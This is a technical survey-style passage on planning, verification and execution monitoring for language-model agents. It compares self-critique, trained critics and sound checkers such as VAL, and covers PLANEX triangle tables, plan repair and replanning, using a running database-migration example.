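- Belief-space planning assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities after each observation and chooses actions by their expected results.

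Suppose the database agent starts with data on both servers but doesn't know whether the copy on B is complete. "Delete" alone is not a conformant plan, because it loses data if the copy is incomplete. A contingent plan could be "check; if the copy is complete, delete; otherwise, copy again and repeat". A belief-space planner could also weigh the effort of checking against the probability of a bad copy.

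These methods represent uncertainty better than a file of guesses does, but Huang and colleagues note that the methods require complete models, which people usually write by hand. A contingent planner can't include a branch for a truncated copy unless its model allows for truncation. Few systems so far combine such planners with models written by a language model.

### When only acting reveals the fact

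Contingent planning works for the database because *check* can reveal whether the copy is complete without changing anything. Some facts have no such sensing action. In Coin Collector, the agent has to move to learn how the distant rooms connect, because looking around the first room doesn't show this.

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in a similar setting. The agent moves around a grid and finds out what a cell contains only by entering it. It has to complete a set of tasks in the right order, and the tasks have meaningless names, so it can't use common sense to guess where to look. They counted moves that no sensible strategy would include, such as circling through explored cells when the agent still needed to find something. The rate of these exploration errors strongly predicted success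 (*R*² = 0.947 on a logarithmic scale), while a similar measure of how badly agents used what they had already found barely predicted it (*R*² = 0.006).

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. Weaker models improved when the software gave them an organised record of what they had explored and found. GPT-4.1 rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 51.9% to 88.9%. The record contained nothing that the agents hadn't already observed, so it helped them by keeping the results of earlier actions available. Some models also stop exploring too soon. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models often spent most of their remaining attempts near the first good area they found, and they did worse than simple programs that explored first and then used the best result.

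Mistakes in these experiments are easy to undo because the agent can walk back out of a cell. Suppose instead that an old billing program still reads from server A, and no document or configuration file mentions it. The agent has made a complete copy on B and checked it. *check* returns the same answer whether or not the billing program exists, so the agent learns nothing about the program by repeating it. More planning doesn't help either, because even a contingent planner that knew such a program might exist would have no observation to branch on before *delete*. The agent finds out about the program only after it has wiped A and the invoices have stopped.

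The agent can still choose a less drastic way to find out, such as blocking access to A for a day and restoring it if anything breaks. This also changes state, and the invoices may still be late, but the data stay on A while the agent waits.

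## Who does the checking: the model itself, a critic or a sound checker

If the agent blocks access to server A for a day, something still has to decide whether anything broke and whether it is now safe to delete. Three kinds of checker could do this:

- The language model that chose the action can judge it in a self-check. It works from the same context as before, including any mistakes in it, and guarantees nothing.
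- A critic, another language model prompted or trained for the job, can judge it. The critic may have information that the agent lacks, and a designer can measure how often its past verdicts were right. A good record still doesn't guarantee the next verdict.
- A sound checker, such as VAL, can test the action against written rules. It never passes an action that breaks those rules in the state it is given. It can't detect a problem that the rules or the state description leave out.

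A second call to the same model, without the reasoning from the first, falls somewhere between a self-check and a critic.

Each kind of checker can work before an action or after it:

| Checker | Before *delete* | After *delete* |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | It rereads its log and decides that the copy is complete. | It reads the server's reply and decides that the move is finished. |
| A critic | Another model reads the log and approves the action. | Another model reviews the finished job and reports a problem. |
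| A sound checker | A program blocks *delete* unless both servers hold the same rows. | A program compares the rows on B with a list made before the move. |

The timing of a check determines how much damage an error does before the check finds it, and the kind of checker affects whether the check finds it at all. The program that compares rows after the delete will reliably report that 40% of the database is missing, but only after those rows are gone. A model that rereads "copy OK" before the delete could still prevent the loss, but it will probably miss the problem.

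Dantas and colleagues' survey classifies each system separately by when it checks and by how formal the check is. Software designs also separate the timing of a check from the kind of checker. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to agents that plan first and execute afterwards, the verifier can be a person, another language model, a small rule-based model or a program that analyses code. Interwhen, a Microsoft library that Lara and Sharma present in *Introducing Interwhen*, checks each step as the agent works, using either symbolic verifiers or language models.

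The debate about the two regimes often conflates when checking happens with how reliable the checker is. For instance, comparing VAL before execution with Reflexion after a failed attempt changes both, so a better result for VAL wouldn't show that earlier checking was the reason.

### The early evidence against self-critique

Language models can make their answers worse by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, accuracy had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4 on school mathematics problems, and from 75.8% to 41.8% for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about common sense. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Many researchers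 in 2023 had expected self-criticism to improve answers, partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

Accuracy rose only when the researchers used the answer key to stop the loop at the first correct answer, which took GPT-4 to 97.5% on the mathematics problems. Stopping there prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but someone who already has the answers doesn't need the model. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion's reported gains on HotpotQA also depended on access to the correct answers. Having copies of a model criticise each other helped, but less than voting. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 76.7% to 83.0%, while a majority vote over the same number of responses reached 88.2%.

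Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared self-critique with sound checkers on tasks where a program can test any answer. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. The other two tasks were Blocksworld and its disguised version. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type, with up to 15 rounds of criticism:

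| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker reports the first error | Sound checker, same prompt each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback. The software asked the same question up to 15 times and kept the first answer that the checker accepted. This preserved most of the gain, so Stechly and colleagues conclude that the model's main contribution was to supply guesses. Blocksworld is a partial exception, because reporting the first error raised success well above the 72% that plain repetition reached even with 25 tries.

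As a checker, GPT-4 both rejected good answers and accepted bad ones. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and 25 of the 30 colourings it accepted were wrong. In Blocksworld, 64 of the 195 plans it accepted were invalid. Wrongly rejecting a plan leads to another attempt, which may be worse, while wrongly accepting one ends the loop with a bad plan.

### Whether the finding still holds

The strongest evidence against it comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), which used models from October 2024, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, and changed how the model criticised its plans. The prompt included the PDDL domain and gave the model the same procedure that VAL follows. For each action in turn, the model had to look up the preconditions, check them against the current state and write out the next state.

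With this prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved greatly. The last column shows what happened when VAL took over the checking:

| Task | No critique | Self-critique | VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |

Taking a majority vote over five critiques raised the first result to 89.3%. On the larger Blocksworld tasks, voting also raised the number of model calls per problem from about 6 to 14. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved too, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld.

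The step-by-step procedure was essential. When Bohnet and colleagues asked Gemini only to reason about whether the plan was correct, without the domain or the instructions to check each action, success on the larger tasks rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. This may explain much of the disagreement with earlier studies. Self-critique worked when the model had correct rules and carried out VAL's method in writing. Its most common error was still accepting bad plans. Where the PDDL already exists, VAL makes the same check without those errors and with very little computation.

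Two other studies count against the claim that models can't correct themselves. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and found that even models without special training for reasoning could recover. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to check answers, which made them much more accurate at judging their own solutions and able to assess other models' solutions.

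Long reasoning doesn't remove the need for an outside check, though. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of three open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Whenever a model wrote a word such as "wait", their software had it write out its current plan, tested that plan with VAL and let the reasoning resume unchanged. When an intermediate plan contained an illegal step, the models revised it only 32% to 37% of the time. They also abandoned valid plans. In the elevator domain, the largest model failed on 32 of 100 tasks, and it had already reached a valid plan in 27 of those 32.

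Xu and colleagues then varied when VAL intervened. The largest model solved 82.8% of the tasks alone, 92.6% with up to three rounds of VAL's feedback on finished plans, 93.2% when VAL interrupted its reasoning instead, and 98.4% with both methods. Because the checker was the same throughout, these figures show the effect of timing more clearly than a comparison between VAL and Reflexion could. The smallest model reached only 19.6% with both methods because it rarely produced a usable plan. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every task.

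A study of data preparation is a useful comparison because it measures a reflective retry separately from other changes to the agent. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 raw data with hidden problems, such as inconsistent units. Before starting work, the model wrote a short plan listing its goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover. Afterwards, a second call reviewed the answer and could send it back. The average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90, a gain of 0.181, and the researchers attributed it as follows:

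| Source of the change | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Planning before the work | +0.103 |
| Accepting answers in a slightly wrong format | +0.087 |
| Review and retry | +0.011 |
| Tasks that got worse | −0.019 |

The review accounts for only about 6% of the gain. It used the submitted answer and the result of a format check but included no tests on the data, so it had little new information to work from. How the rest of the gain divides between the other two sources is uncertain, because the researchers could rescore only about 30% of the runs that had failed on format. Two weaker models gained nothing from the whole procedure.

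So the claim that self-critique generally makes answers worse is out of date, at least for planning tasks with explicit rules. The evidence still favors a sound checker over self-critique. In Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld and Logistics tests, VAL always did at least slightly better than self-critique, and Xu and colleagues got large gains by adding VAL to reasoning models. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which probably check formal plans more accurately. But greater capability hasn't made self-checks dependable. In the robot tasks described earlier, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 still detected anomalies and then dismissed them.

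### An accurate critic that did harm

A separate critic avoids some of these problems, and a designer can train it on records of past failures. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to predict from an agent's latest step whether the run would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, which means it gives a random step from a failed run a higher risk score than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time.

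When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the latest action and let the agent try again, or carried out the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task. Vasudev and colleagues tested this with three agents on HotpotQA, on GAIA (a set of tasks for general assistants) and on ALFWorld:

| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
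| HotpotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotpotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

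The same critic lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score on HotpotQA by 26 points with the undo method and left GLM-4.7's unchanged. It helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway.

In every HotpotQA run that the critic spoiled, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and the agent had the right answer at once. The critic interrupted, the agent began searching, the critic interrupted the search, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of runs in which MiniMax gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

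The interruptions themselves caused much of the drop in performance, regardless of the critic's accuracy. Qwen solved 49% of the HotpotQA tasks when interrupted at random as often as the critic would have interrupted it, compared with 51% when the critic interrupted it and 57% with no interruptions. A critic with 14 billion parameters was no better at predicting failure. More varied training data might have improved its predictions, but correctly predicting that a run will fail doesn't identify what the agent should do instead.

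### When an intervention helps

Whether a critic helps depends on three rates, which a designer can estimate by running the same tasks with and without it:

- *p* is the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention.
- *r* is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes.
- *d* is the share of the agent's successes that the intervention turns into failures.

Out of *N* tasks, *pN* would fail, and the intervention rescues *prN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* would succeed, and it spoils (1 − *p*)*dN* of those. The success rate therefore changes by

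*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

This is positive when *pr* > *d* − *pd*, or *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, which gives the condition

*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The threshold is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent's failure rate was above it, so the intervention should help, and the size of the gain is

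0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045.

This is about 4.5 percentage points. Out of 100 tasks, the intervention would turn about 10.7 failures into successes and about 6.2 successes into failures. It helps even though *d* is nearly five times *r*, because so few tasks would have succeeded without it. The paper's discussion sometimes includes the claim that *d* must be smaller than *r*, but its equations don't require this. If the agent failed only half the time and *d* and *r* stayed the same, the intervention would lower the success rate by 22 percentage points.

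The pilot measured a gain of 4.7 points with the undo method. Its agreement with the formula is weak support for the method, because the formula only rearranges the pilot's own counts. The full test on 202 tasks is better evidence. The warning gained 2.8 points there and the undo method 2.1, so the pilot gave the right direction but overestimated the size. The pilot's estimate of *d* had to be rough because an agent that succeeds 10.7% of the time solves only about five of 50 tasks in one pass. The result is also sensitive to *r*, and a rescue rate of 7% instead of 12% would have left almost no gain.

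Even a perfect predictor of failure would have had limited value. Applying the undo method only to runs that were going to fail would have added 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA, while running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between finished runs when *d* is larger than *r*. This suits questions and code, but not the database agent, which can't restore the original after a run has deleted it.

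### Checking actions with symbolic rules

If a sound checker's rules are correct and none is unnecessary, it never interrupts a run that follows them. *d* then includes only runs that would have reached the goal by breaking a rule, which the checker exists to prevent. This is probably part of why VAL's interruptions helped Xu and colleagues' models while the trained critic's interruptions did harm.

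In *VerAct*, Nguyen argues that a language model should propose each action and a symbolic program should decide whether it is safe. The constraints include medication limits, financial thresholds and steps that must come first. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, VerAct succeeded 80.1% of the time and never violated a constraint. Guardrails that relied on generated code succeeded 15.4% of the time.

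Nguyen also had language models verify their own actions, which reduced performance by 41% (this could be a relative drop or a drop in percentage points). Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the problems and arithmetic errors for 33.5%. An ordinary program can easily avoid both. The absence of violations is less surprising than the success rate, because a sound checker prevents violations of its rules by design and could do so by blocking every action.

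Blocking an action does not finish the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah and Sah, 2026) tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. Runtime enforcement intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks safely, so *r* in the formula was very low. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, and note that the result still needs independent replication. Blocking *delete* likewise protects the data on A, but the agent still has to work out that the copy is incomplete and make another.

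### Rules that cover only part of a task

The main objection to sound checkers is that they cover only what somebody has formalised. VerAct's record of no violations applies only to the constraints in its checker. A program that enforces a maximum dose but has no rule about allergies will pass a prescription that could kill an allergic patient, and the original database model passes the truncated copy. A critic might catch either problem without a specific rule, because its training text covered allergies and failed transfers. Dantas and colleagues found no system that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to what users meant, and that also kept the agent as useful as before.

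This limits what a designer can claim for a checker, but partial rules are still useful. The rule against wiping the only copy blocks the plan "delete, copy" every time, no matter how confident the model is or how persuasive the text in its context is. Once somebody adds a rule to compare the rows, the checker also blocks truncated copies on every later task.

Several systems show gains from incomplete rules. *RefineAct* (Batole, 2026) tests each proposed action against a knowledge base written in the logic language Prolog, then allows the action, asks the user to confirm it or blocks it with corrective feedback. This made the agent both safer and more helpful. On 144 tasks in five domains, the share with failures fell from 77% to 39%, and the average quality of the results rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. In the remaining 39% of tasks, the checks missed failures or could not repair them.

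*VReAct* (2026) separates fixed checks, which are free to run, from an optional language-model judge. In a pilot with ten questions and 47 runs, the fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections. The version with checks but no planner answered eight questions and declined the other two, while the versions without checks answered none because they ran out of steps or tokens. The pilot is too small to measure accuracy, but it suggests that simple rules can at least stop an agent from running until it hits its limits without giving an answer.

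Designers can also plan for a model that keeps producing unacceptable output. In *SEVerA*, software rejects any output that breaks a formal contract and, if necessary, substitutes a fallback already proved to satisfy the contract. The system had no constraint violations and did better on its tasks than agents without constraints. *VeriGuard* also checks the rules themselves, first verifying a generated policy against safety specifications and then testing each action against the policy.

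A designer can use a critic for whatever the rules leave out and keep the sound checker's guarantee, as long as both must approve each action. Stechly and colleagues expect real systems to combine many partial critics in this way and treat their agreement as verification. But each added critic also increases the chance of blocking a good action. If three critics each independently reject 10% of good actions, together they will reject 27%.

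The harm those rejections do depends on how the agent responds. If the database agent abandons its plan whenever a critic objects, a false alarm can spoil a sound migration, much as the interruptions spoiled correct answers on HotpotQA. If the agent instead asks a person before it deletes anything, a false alarm only causes a short delay, during which the data stay on both servers.

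## Monitoring and repair while a plan is running

When a checker blocks an action or an action fails, the agent has to decide which of its remaining steps still make sense. Execution monitoring helps it decide by comparing the observed state, as the plan runs, with what the rest of the plan needs. PLANEX, the program that supervised the robot Shakey, made this comparison using a table it had built from the plan before the first step.

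### Working backwards from the goal

For each point in the plan, PLANEX needs a list of the facts that must hold for all the remaining steps to work. Fikes calls this list a kernel. If *K*ᵢ is the kernel before action *i* of an *n*-step plan, PLANEX computes the kernels in reverse order:

1. The last kernel, *K*ₙ₊₁, contains the facts that the goal requires.
2. Each earlier kernel *K*ᵢ contains the preconditions of action *i*, plus every fact in *K*ᵢ₊₁ that action *i* does not add.

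Take the plan "copy, check, delete". *Check* compares the two servers, so it needs the data on both, and it adds the fact that the copy is intact, which *delete* requires. Suppose the goal now requires an intact copy too. The kernels are then:

- *K*₄, after *delete*: data on B, copy intact, A empty.
- *K*₃, before *delete*: data on A, data on B, copy intact. "A empty" drops out because *delete* will add it.
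- *K*₂, before *check*: data on A, data on B. "Copy intact" drops out because *check* will add it.
- *K*₁, before *copy*: data on A.

If the facts in a kernel hold and the actions work as modeled, the agent can reach the goal by executing the remaining steps in order.

Fikes and colleagues stored all the kernels in one "triangle table". Each row is for an action or the goal, and each column is for the source of a fact. This version leaves out side effects that no later step uses:

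| | Initial state | *copy* | *check* | *delete* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *copy* needs | data on A | | | |
| *check* needs | data on A | data on B | | |
| *delete* needs | data on A | data on B | copy intact | |
| The goal needs | | data on B | copy intact | A empty |

The kernel before an action consists of the cells in that action's row and every row below it, in the columns to the left of the action's own column. For *delete*, these are the cells in the bottom two rows of the first three columns.

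The table also records why each fact matters. For instance, *delete* depends on *check* to establish that the copy is intact. Planning researchers call such a record a causal link. It consists of an action, a fact that the action makes true, and a later step that relies on the fact.

### Skipping, repeating or asking for a new plan

After every action, PLANEX looks for the latest kernel that holds, starting from the end of the plan. If the last kernel holds, the task is finished. If an earlier one holds, PLANEX executes the action that follows it. If none holds, PLANEX calls the planner, STRIPS. For the database plan, this rule gives:

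| Situation | Latest kernel that holds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague has already put the data on B. | *K*₂ | Skip *copy* and run *check*. |
| The connection dropped and nothing reached B. | *K*₁ | Run *copy* again. |
| *Check* found an intact copy. | *K*₃ | Run *delete*. |
| Somebody wiped A before the copy, but server C has a backup. | none | Ask for a new plan. |

The truncated copy is a harder case. The tool returns "copy OK", so the system records that the data are on B. *K*₂ then holds, and PLANEX runs *check*, which finds that 40% of the rows are missing. If the system then just doesn't record "copy intact", *K*₂ still holds and PLANEX runs *check* again. This could repeat forever, because Fikes's algorithm doesn't limit repetitions. If the system also removes "data on B", the latest kernel that holds is *K*₁, and PLANEX makes a new copy.

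Copying again helps if a dropped connection caused the problem, but if the tool always stops after a million rows, PLANEX will alternate between *copy* and *check* without making progress. The data on A stay safe because *K*₃ never holds, so PLANEX never reaches *delete*.

The three-box scenario that Fikes worked through in advance includes all three responses. When the robot bumps into the unlisted box, it adds the box to its model, and PLANEX repeats the move along a route that avoids it. When the robot does not touch the misplaced box, it takes a picture and finds the box already next to the second one, so PLANEX skips the first push. When the robot finds the door closed, no kernel holds.

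PLANEX gives STRIPS every kernel as a possible goal, because reaching any of them would put the robot back on the original plan. STRIPS finds a five-step detour through two other doors to the kernel that precedes the final push, and PLANEX then carries out that push from the original plan. Likewise, if A has lost its data and C has a backup, copying from C to A makes *K*₁ true, and the agent can continue with "copy, check, delete".

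PLANEX could also repeat steps with different objects. If the robot finds a locked door between the second and third rooms of its route, it may be able to reuse the first part of the plan to go through a fourth room instead.

Fikes and colleagues considered computing a new plan after every step, which would have made much of this unnecessary, but rejected it as too slow. STRIPS took between two and twelve minutes to find plans of four to seven steps. Planners today often need only seconds, so this objection is now much weaker.

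Testing facts was also slow because PLANEX used a theorem prover for each test, so it tested each entry in the table at most once per search. In the database table, if the data are not on B, PLANEX can rule out *K*₂, *K*₃ and *K*₄ together. A language-model agent may need a tool call to check each fact, so it would also benefit from checking each one at most once per search.

### What a monitor can watch

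A monitor can check whether the next action is applicable, whether the rest of the plan will still work, or whether a better plan has become available.

Suppose an administrator revokes the agent's permission to delete from A just before the copying starts. *Copy* is still applicable, so a monitor that checks only the next action won't detect the problem until the agent has spent hours copying. Checking the rest of the plan can reveal it immediately, provided the model includes the permission.

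PLANEX monitors the rest of the plan and detects some shortcuts, such as a copy that a colleague has already made, but only those that let it skip steps of its own plan. If somebody installs a tool that moves a database with one command, PLANEX doesn't detect the shortcut because no kernel includes it. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues) cites earlier research on identifying during planning the conditions under which a more effective plan would become possible.

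An unexpected state doesn't always need a response. If a stray log file appears on B, the state differs from the predicted one, but every remaining step still works. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such anomalies from cases where the remaining plan is predicted to fail. The paper compares three repair programs for hierarchical planning, where a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. One program, Rewrite, computes a new plan after any anomaly and was often the slowest.

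The other two programs first look for a step that will fail. SHOPFixer uses causal links to find steps that depend on a changed fact, whereas IPyHOPPER simulates the remaining steps from the observed state. Simulation needs little preparation and was sometimes faster on small problems, while causal links helped more on large ones. SHOPFixer also checks the conditions for starting each larger task. For example, a company might allow database moves only at night, even though each command works at any hour. IPyHOPPER checks conditions only for actions, so it could accept a repair that starts a move in the afternoon.

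A ReAct loop checks, at most, whether the next action is applicable, usually by trying it and reading the error. Even if the agent has written a plan, the loop doesn't compare the remaining steps with the current state. The agent often continues simply because it hasn't seen an error message.

This is the weakest of the available signals. It covers only the action that has just run, not later steps or changes that other people make. It is also unreliable for that action, as "copy OK" shows. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) found that 34% of the actions of GPT-5 nano, a small model, were valid but changed nothing on the web page.

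In one example, the agent had to find deals for Great Escape, an amusement park. It clicked on a search result for a different park, Great Adventure, and the software reported success because the click had worked. The agent then tried and failed three times to select Great Escape from a menu. Between attempts it clicked on the menu again, which also counted as a success. A check for the intended effect, that the site now showed Great Escape, would have failed after each of these actions.

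### Retrying, repairing and replanning

Once a monitor has found a problem, the agent has three main options:

- Retrying means executing the same action again. This suits a dropped connection.
- Repairing means changing part of the plan and keeping as much of the rest as possible. If the tool cannot copy more than a million rows, the agent can copy the database in two parts and keep *check* and *delete*.
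- Replanning means computing a new plan from the current state, without regard to the old one. The new plan may use a backup service instead of the copying tool.

PLANEX's detours are a form of repair, since STRIPS only has to find a way back to the old plan. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes a more general set of operations for changing a plan, such as inserting new goals for the planner to solve. SIPE, a planning system also developed at SRI, used the plan's recorded rationale to find problems and possible fixes.

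Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that changing a few steps of a plan is not, in general, easier than starting over. They studied whether, given an old plan and a new task, there is a plan that solves the new task and keeps at least *k* steps of the old one.

If *k* = 0, this is the question of whether any plan exists, so modifying a plan can't be easier than planning in the worst case. For some restricted types of task, it is harder. A program can find a new plan in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size), but deciding whether *k* old steps can stay is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. Nebel and Koehler proved this for modifications that keep the old steps in their original order. It holds even if the new goal differs from the old one in only one fact.

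The extra difficulty comes from choosing which steps to keep. A plan with *n* steps has 2ⁿ possible selections, and a selection that looks promising may be impossible to complete. A planner that starts afresh can accept any plan that works.

These are worst-case results, and Nebel and Koehler expected repair to be faster in some situations. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) tested this by adapting the planner LPG to repair plans. The repairs kept more of the old plan than replanning did, and LPG could produce them more efficiently. A typical disturbance breaks only a few steps, so a planner that starts from the old plan has less left to solve. This is consistent with the proof, which also covers tasks where a small change affects the whole plan.

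Fox and colleagues' repair program, LPG, handled changes to the initial state but not disturbances in the middle of a plan. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, extended LPG to handle these and tested it alongside their own program, SHOPFixer. They used more than 700 problems from three standard planning domains, with random mishaps such as lost rock samples and power failures. Each mishap broke the plan but left the task solvable, so the experiments did not cover mistakes that make the goal unreachable.

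With both SHOPFixer and LPG, repaired plans resembled the originals more than new plans did. Repair was clearly faster than planning again with SHOPFixer, but with LPG it was clearly faster in only one domain. In another domain, LPG took between 0.02 and 0.05 seconds whether it repaired the plan or made a new one, so repair couldn't save a noticeable amount of time. SHOPFixer has to store causal links while it plans, but this added little to the planning time.

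### When a similar plan is worth having

Researchers call a repair method stable if it keeps the new plan close to the old one. Fox and colleagues measured closeness by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If π is the old plan and π′ the new one, the distance is

|π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

where repeated actions count separately. Copying the database in two parts replaces one action with two others, so the repaired plan is at distance 3 from "copy, check, delete".

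Stability matters most when people have already approved the plan, because after a small repair they only need to review the changed steps and their effects on the rest. It also matters when others have arranged their work around the plan, such as by scheduling staff for the hour of the delete. Goldman and colleagues note that radical changes made to fix trivial problems confuse users. Nebel and Koehler say that keeping as many old steps as possible makes sense only if dropping a planned step has a drawback. If nobody has seen the plan and nothing depends on it, the agent may as well use the best new plan it can find.

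A small distance does not mean the new plan is safe. "Copy, delete" is at distance 1 from the approved plan, closer than the harmless repair, yet it omits the only step that can detect a truncated copy. "Delete, check, copy" is at distance 0, because the measure ignores order. Goldman and colleagues criticise the measure partly for this reason, and prefer one that compresses two plans to estimate how much information they share. But compression can't identify which missing step is dangerous. A validator still has to check the repaired plan from the current state, and anyone who reviews it needs to see which steps were removed and which were added.

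### Replanning on live websites

Aghzal and colleagues studied replanning by language models in 104 tasks on real websites. GPT-5 nano first wrote a plan of subgoals, such as filtering a list by price, either in English or in a format based on PDDL. It then tried to achieve each subgoal with clicks and other actions, and a second call to the model judged whether it had succeeded. If a subgoal failed repeatedly, the agent could replan once, either continuing from its last success or starting over.

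The researchers compared the plans with plans based on human annotations. These are the shares of human steps that had an exact counterpart in the agent's plan, or none at all:

| | English, first plan | English, replanned | PDDL, first plan | PDDL, replanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counterpart | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| No counterpart | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

Replanning made the plans less like the human ones, but the agents completed more subgoals and more tasks. Aghzal and colleagues attribute this to the agents having explored the site by then, so that their new plans suited it better. This is plausible, and it is the usual argument for looking before committing to further steps. A plan may be right for the agent's current page even if a person would have written a different one.

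This evidence has two weaknesses. Agents that chose to continue their old plan were told to list only the remaining steps, so the comparison may have counted completed steps as missing, which could explain much of the rise from 2.2% to 14.5%. The replanning agents also had extra time on the site, as Reflexion agents do when they get more attempts, and they were not compared with agents that spent that time retrying the old plan.

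Replanning could not solve the agents' main problem, which was carrying out the steps. Even with human plans, they succeeded on only 36.4% of the tasks. The judge of each subgoal was also fallible, agreeing with a human reviewer in 41 of 50 cases. The agent abandons a working plan if the judge wrongly reports a failure, and builds its next steps on a result that does not exist if the judge wrongly reports success. Two other small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse than GPT-5 nano, and Gemini gained little from replanning. Stronger models may well handle web pages better.

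### A planner in charge of booking agents

In a 2026 demonstration, Daneshi and colleagues combined a classical planner with language-model agents in a different way. The planner, Fast Downward, makes a travel plan in PDDL, and an agent using the language model Gemma 4 31B carries out each action, such as booking a flight. The agent looks up the available options and chooses one. It has access to the traveller's budget, which the PDDL model does not include. After each booking, a monitor examines the result and sorts any problem into one of two types.

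In an execution failure, the agent books nothing of the requested type. It may have invented a booking, run out of room for its reasoning or failed to choose among the options. The system simply retries.

In the other type, the booking succeeds but breaks the plan. The agent might find that the planned hotel is too expensive and book a cheaper one elsewhere. The system then keeps this booking, adds it to the PDDL problem and has the planner recompute the remaining steps. Or the times may clash, for example if a taxi reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in. The system then drops the booking that caused the clash, keeps the others and replans. Dropping a real booking also requires a way to cancel it.

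A loop that watches for error messages would catch many failures of the first type but miss a successful booking that breaks the plan. For example, the booking agent might book a cheaper hotel when a later step, perhaps a taxi ride, depends on the original one. The system reduces such conflicts by giving the booking agent the plan's causal links, so that it can consider later steps when it chooses.

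The demonstration includes no success rates, so it shows only that the design can work. The design's weakest point is probably its record of the current state. A second language-model agent decides which facts each booking has changed, and the planner relies on its answer. If the agent records the wrong hotel, Fast Downward will produce a plan that is valid for the recorded bookings but doesn't fit the actual ones. The system also has no response when every option exceeds the budget. Daneshi and colleagues suggest undoing earlier bookings to free up money, but leave this to future work.

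### The record that a text-only loop lacks

A ReAct agent's transcript may contain every fact that PLANEX would need, but it doesn't record which facts each later step depends on. The agent can read "copy OK" and its earlier note about deleting the original, but it won't know that the deletion depends on an intact copy unless it works out the connection again.

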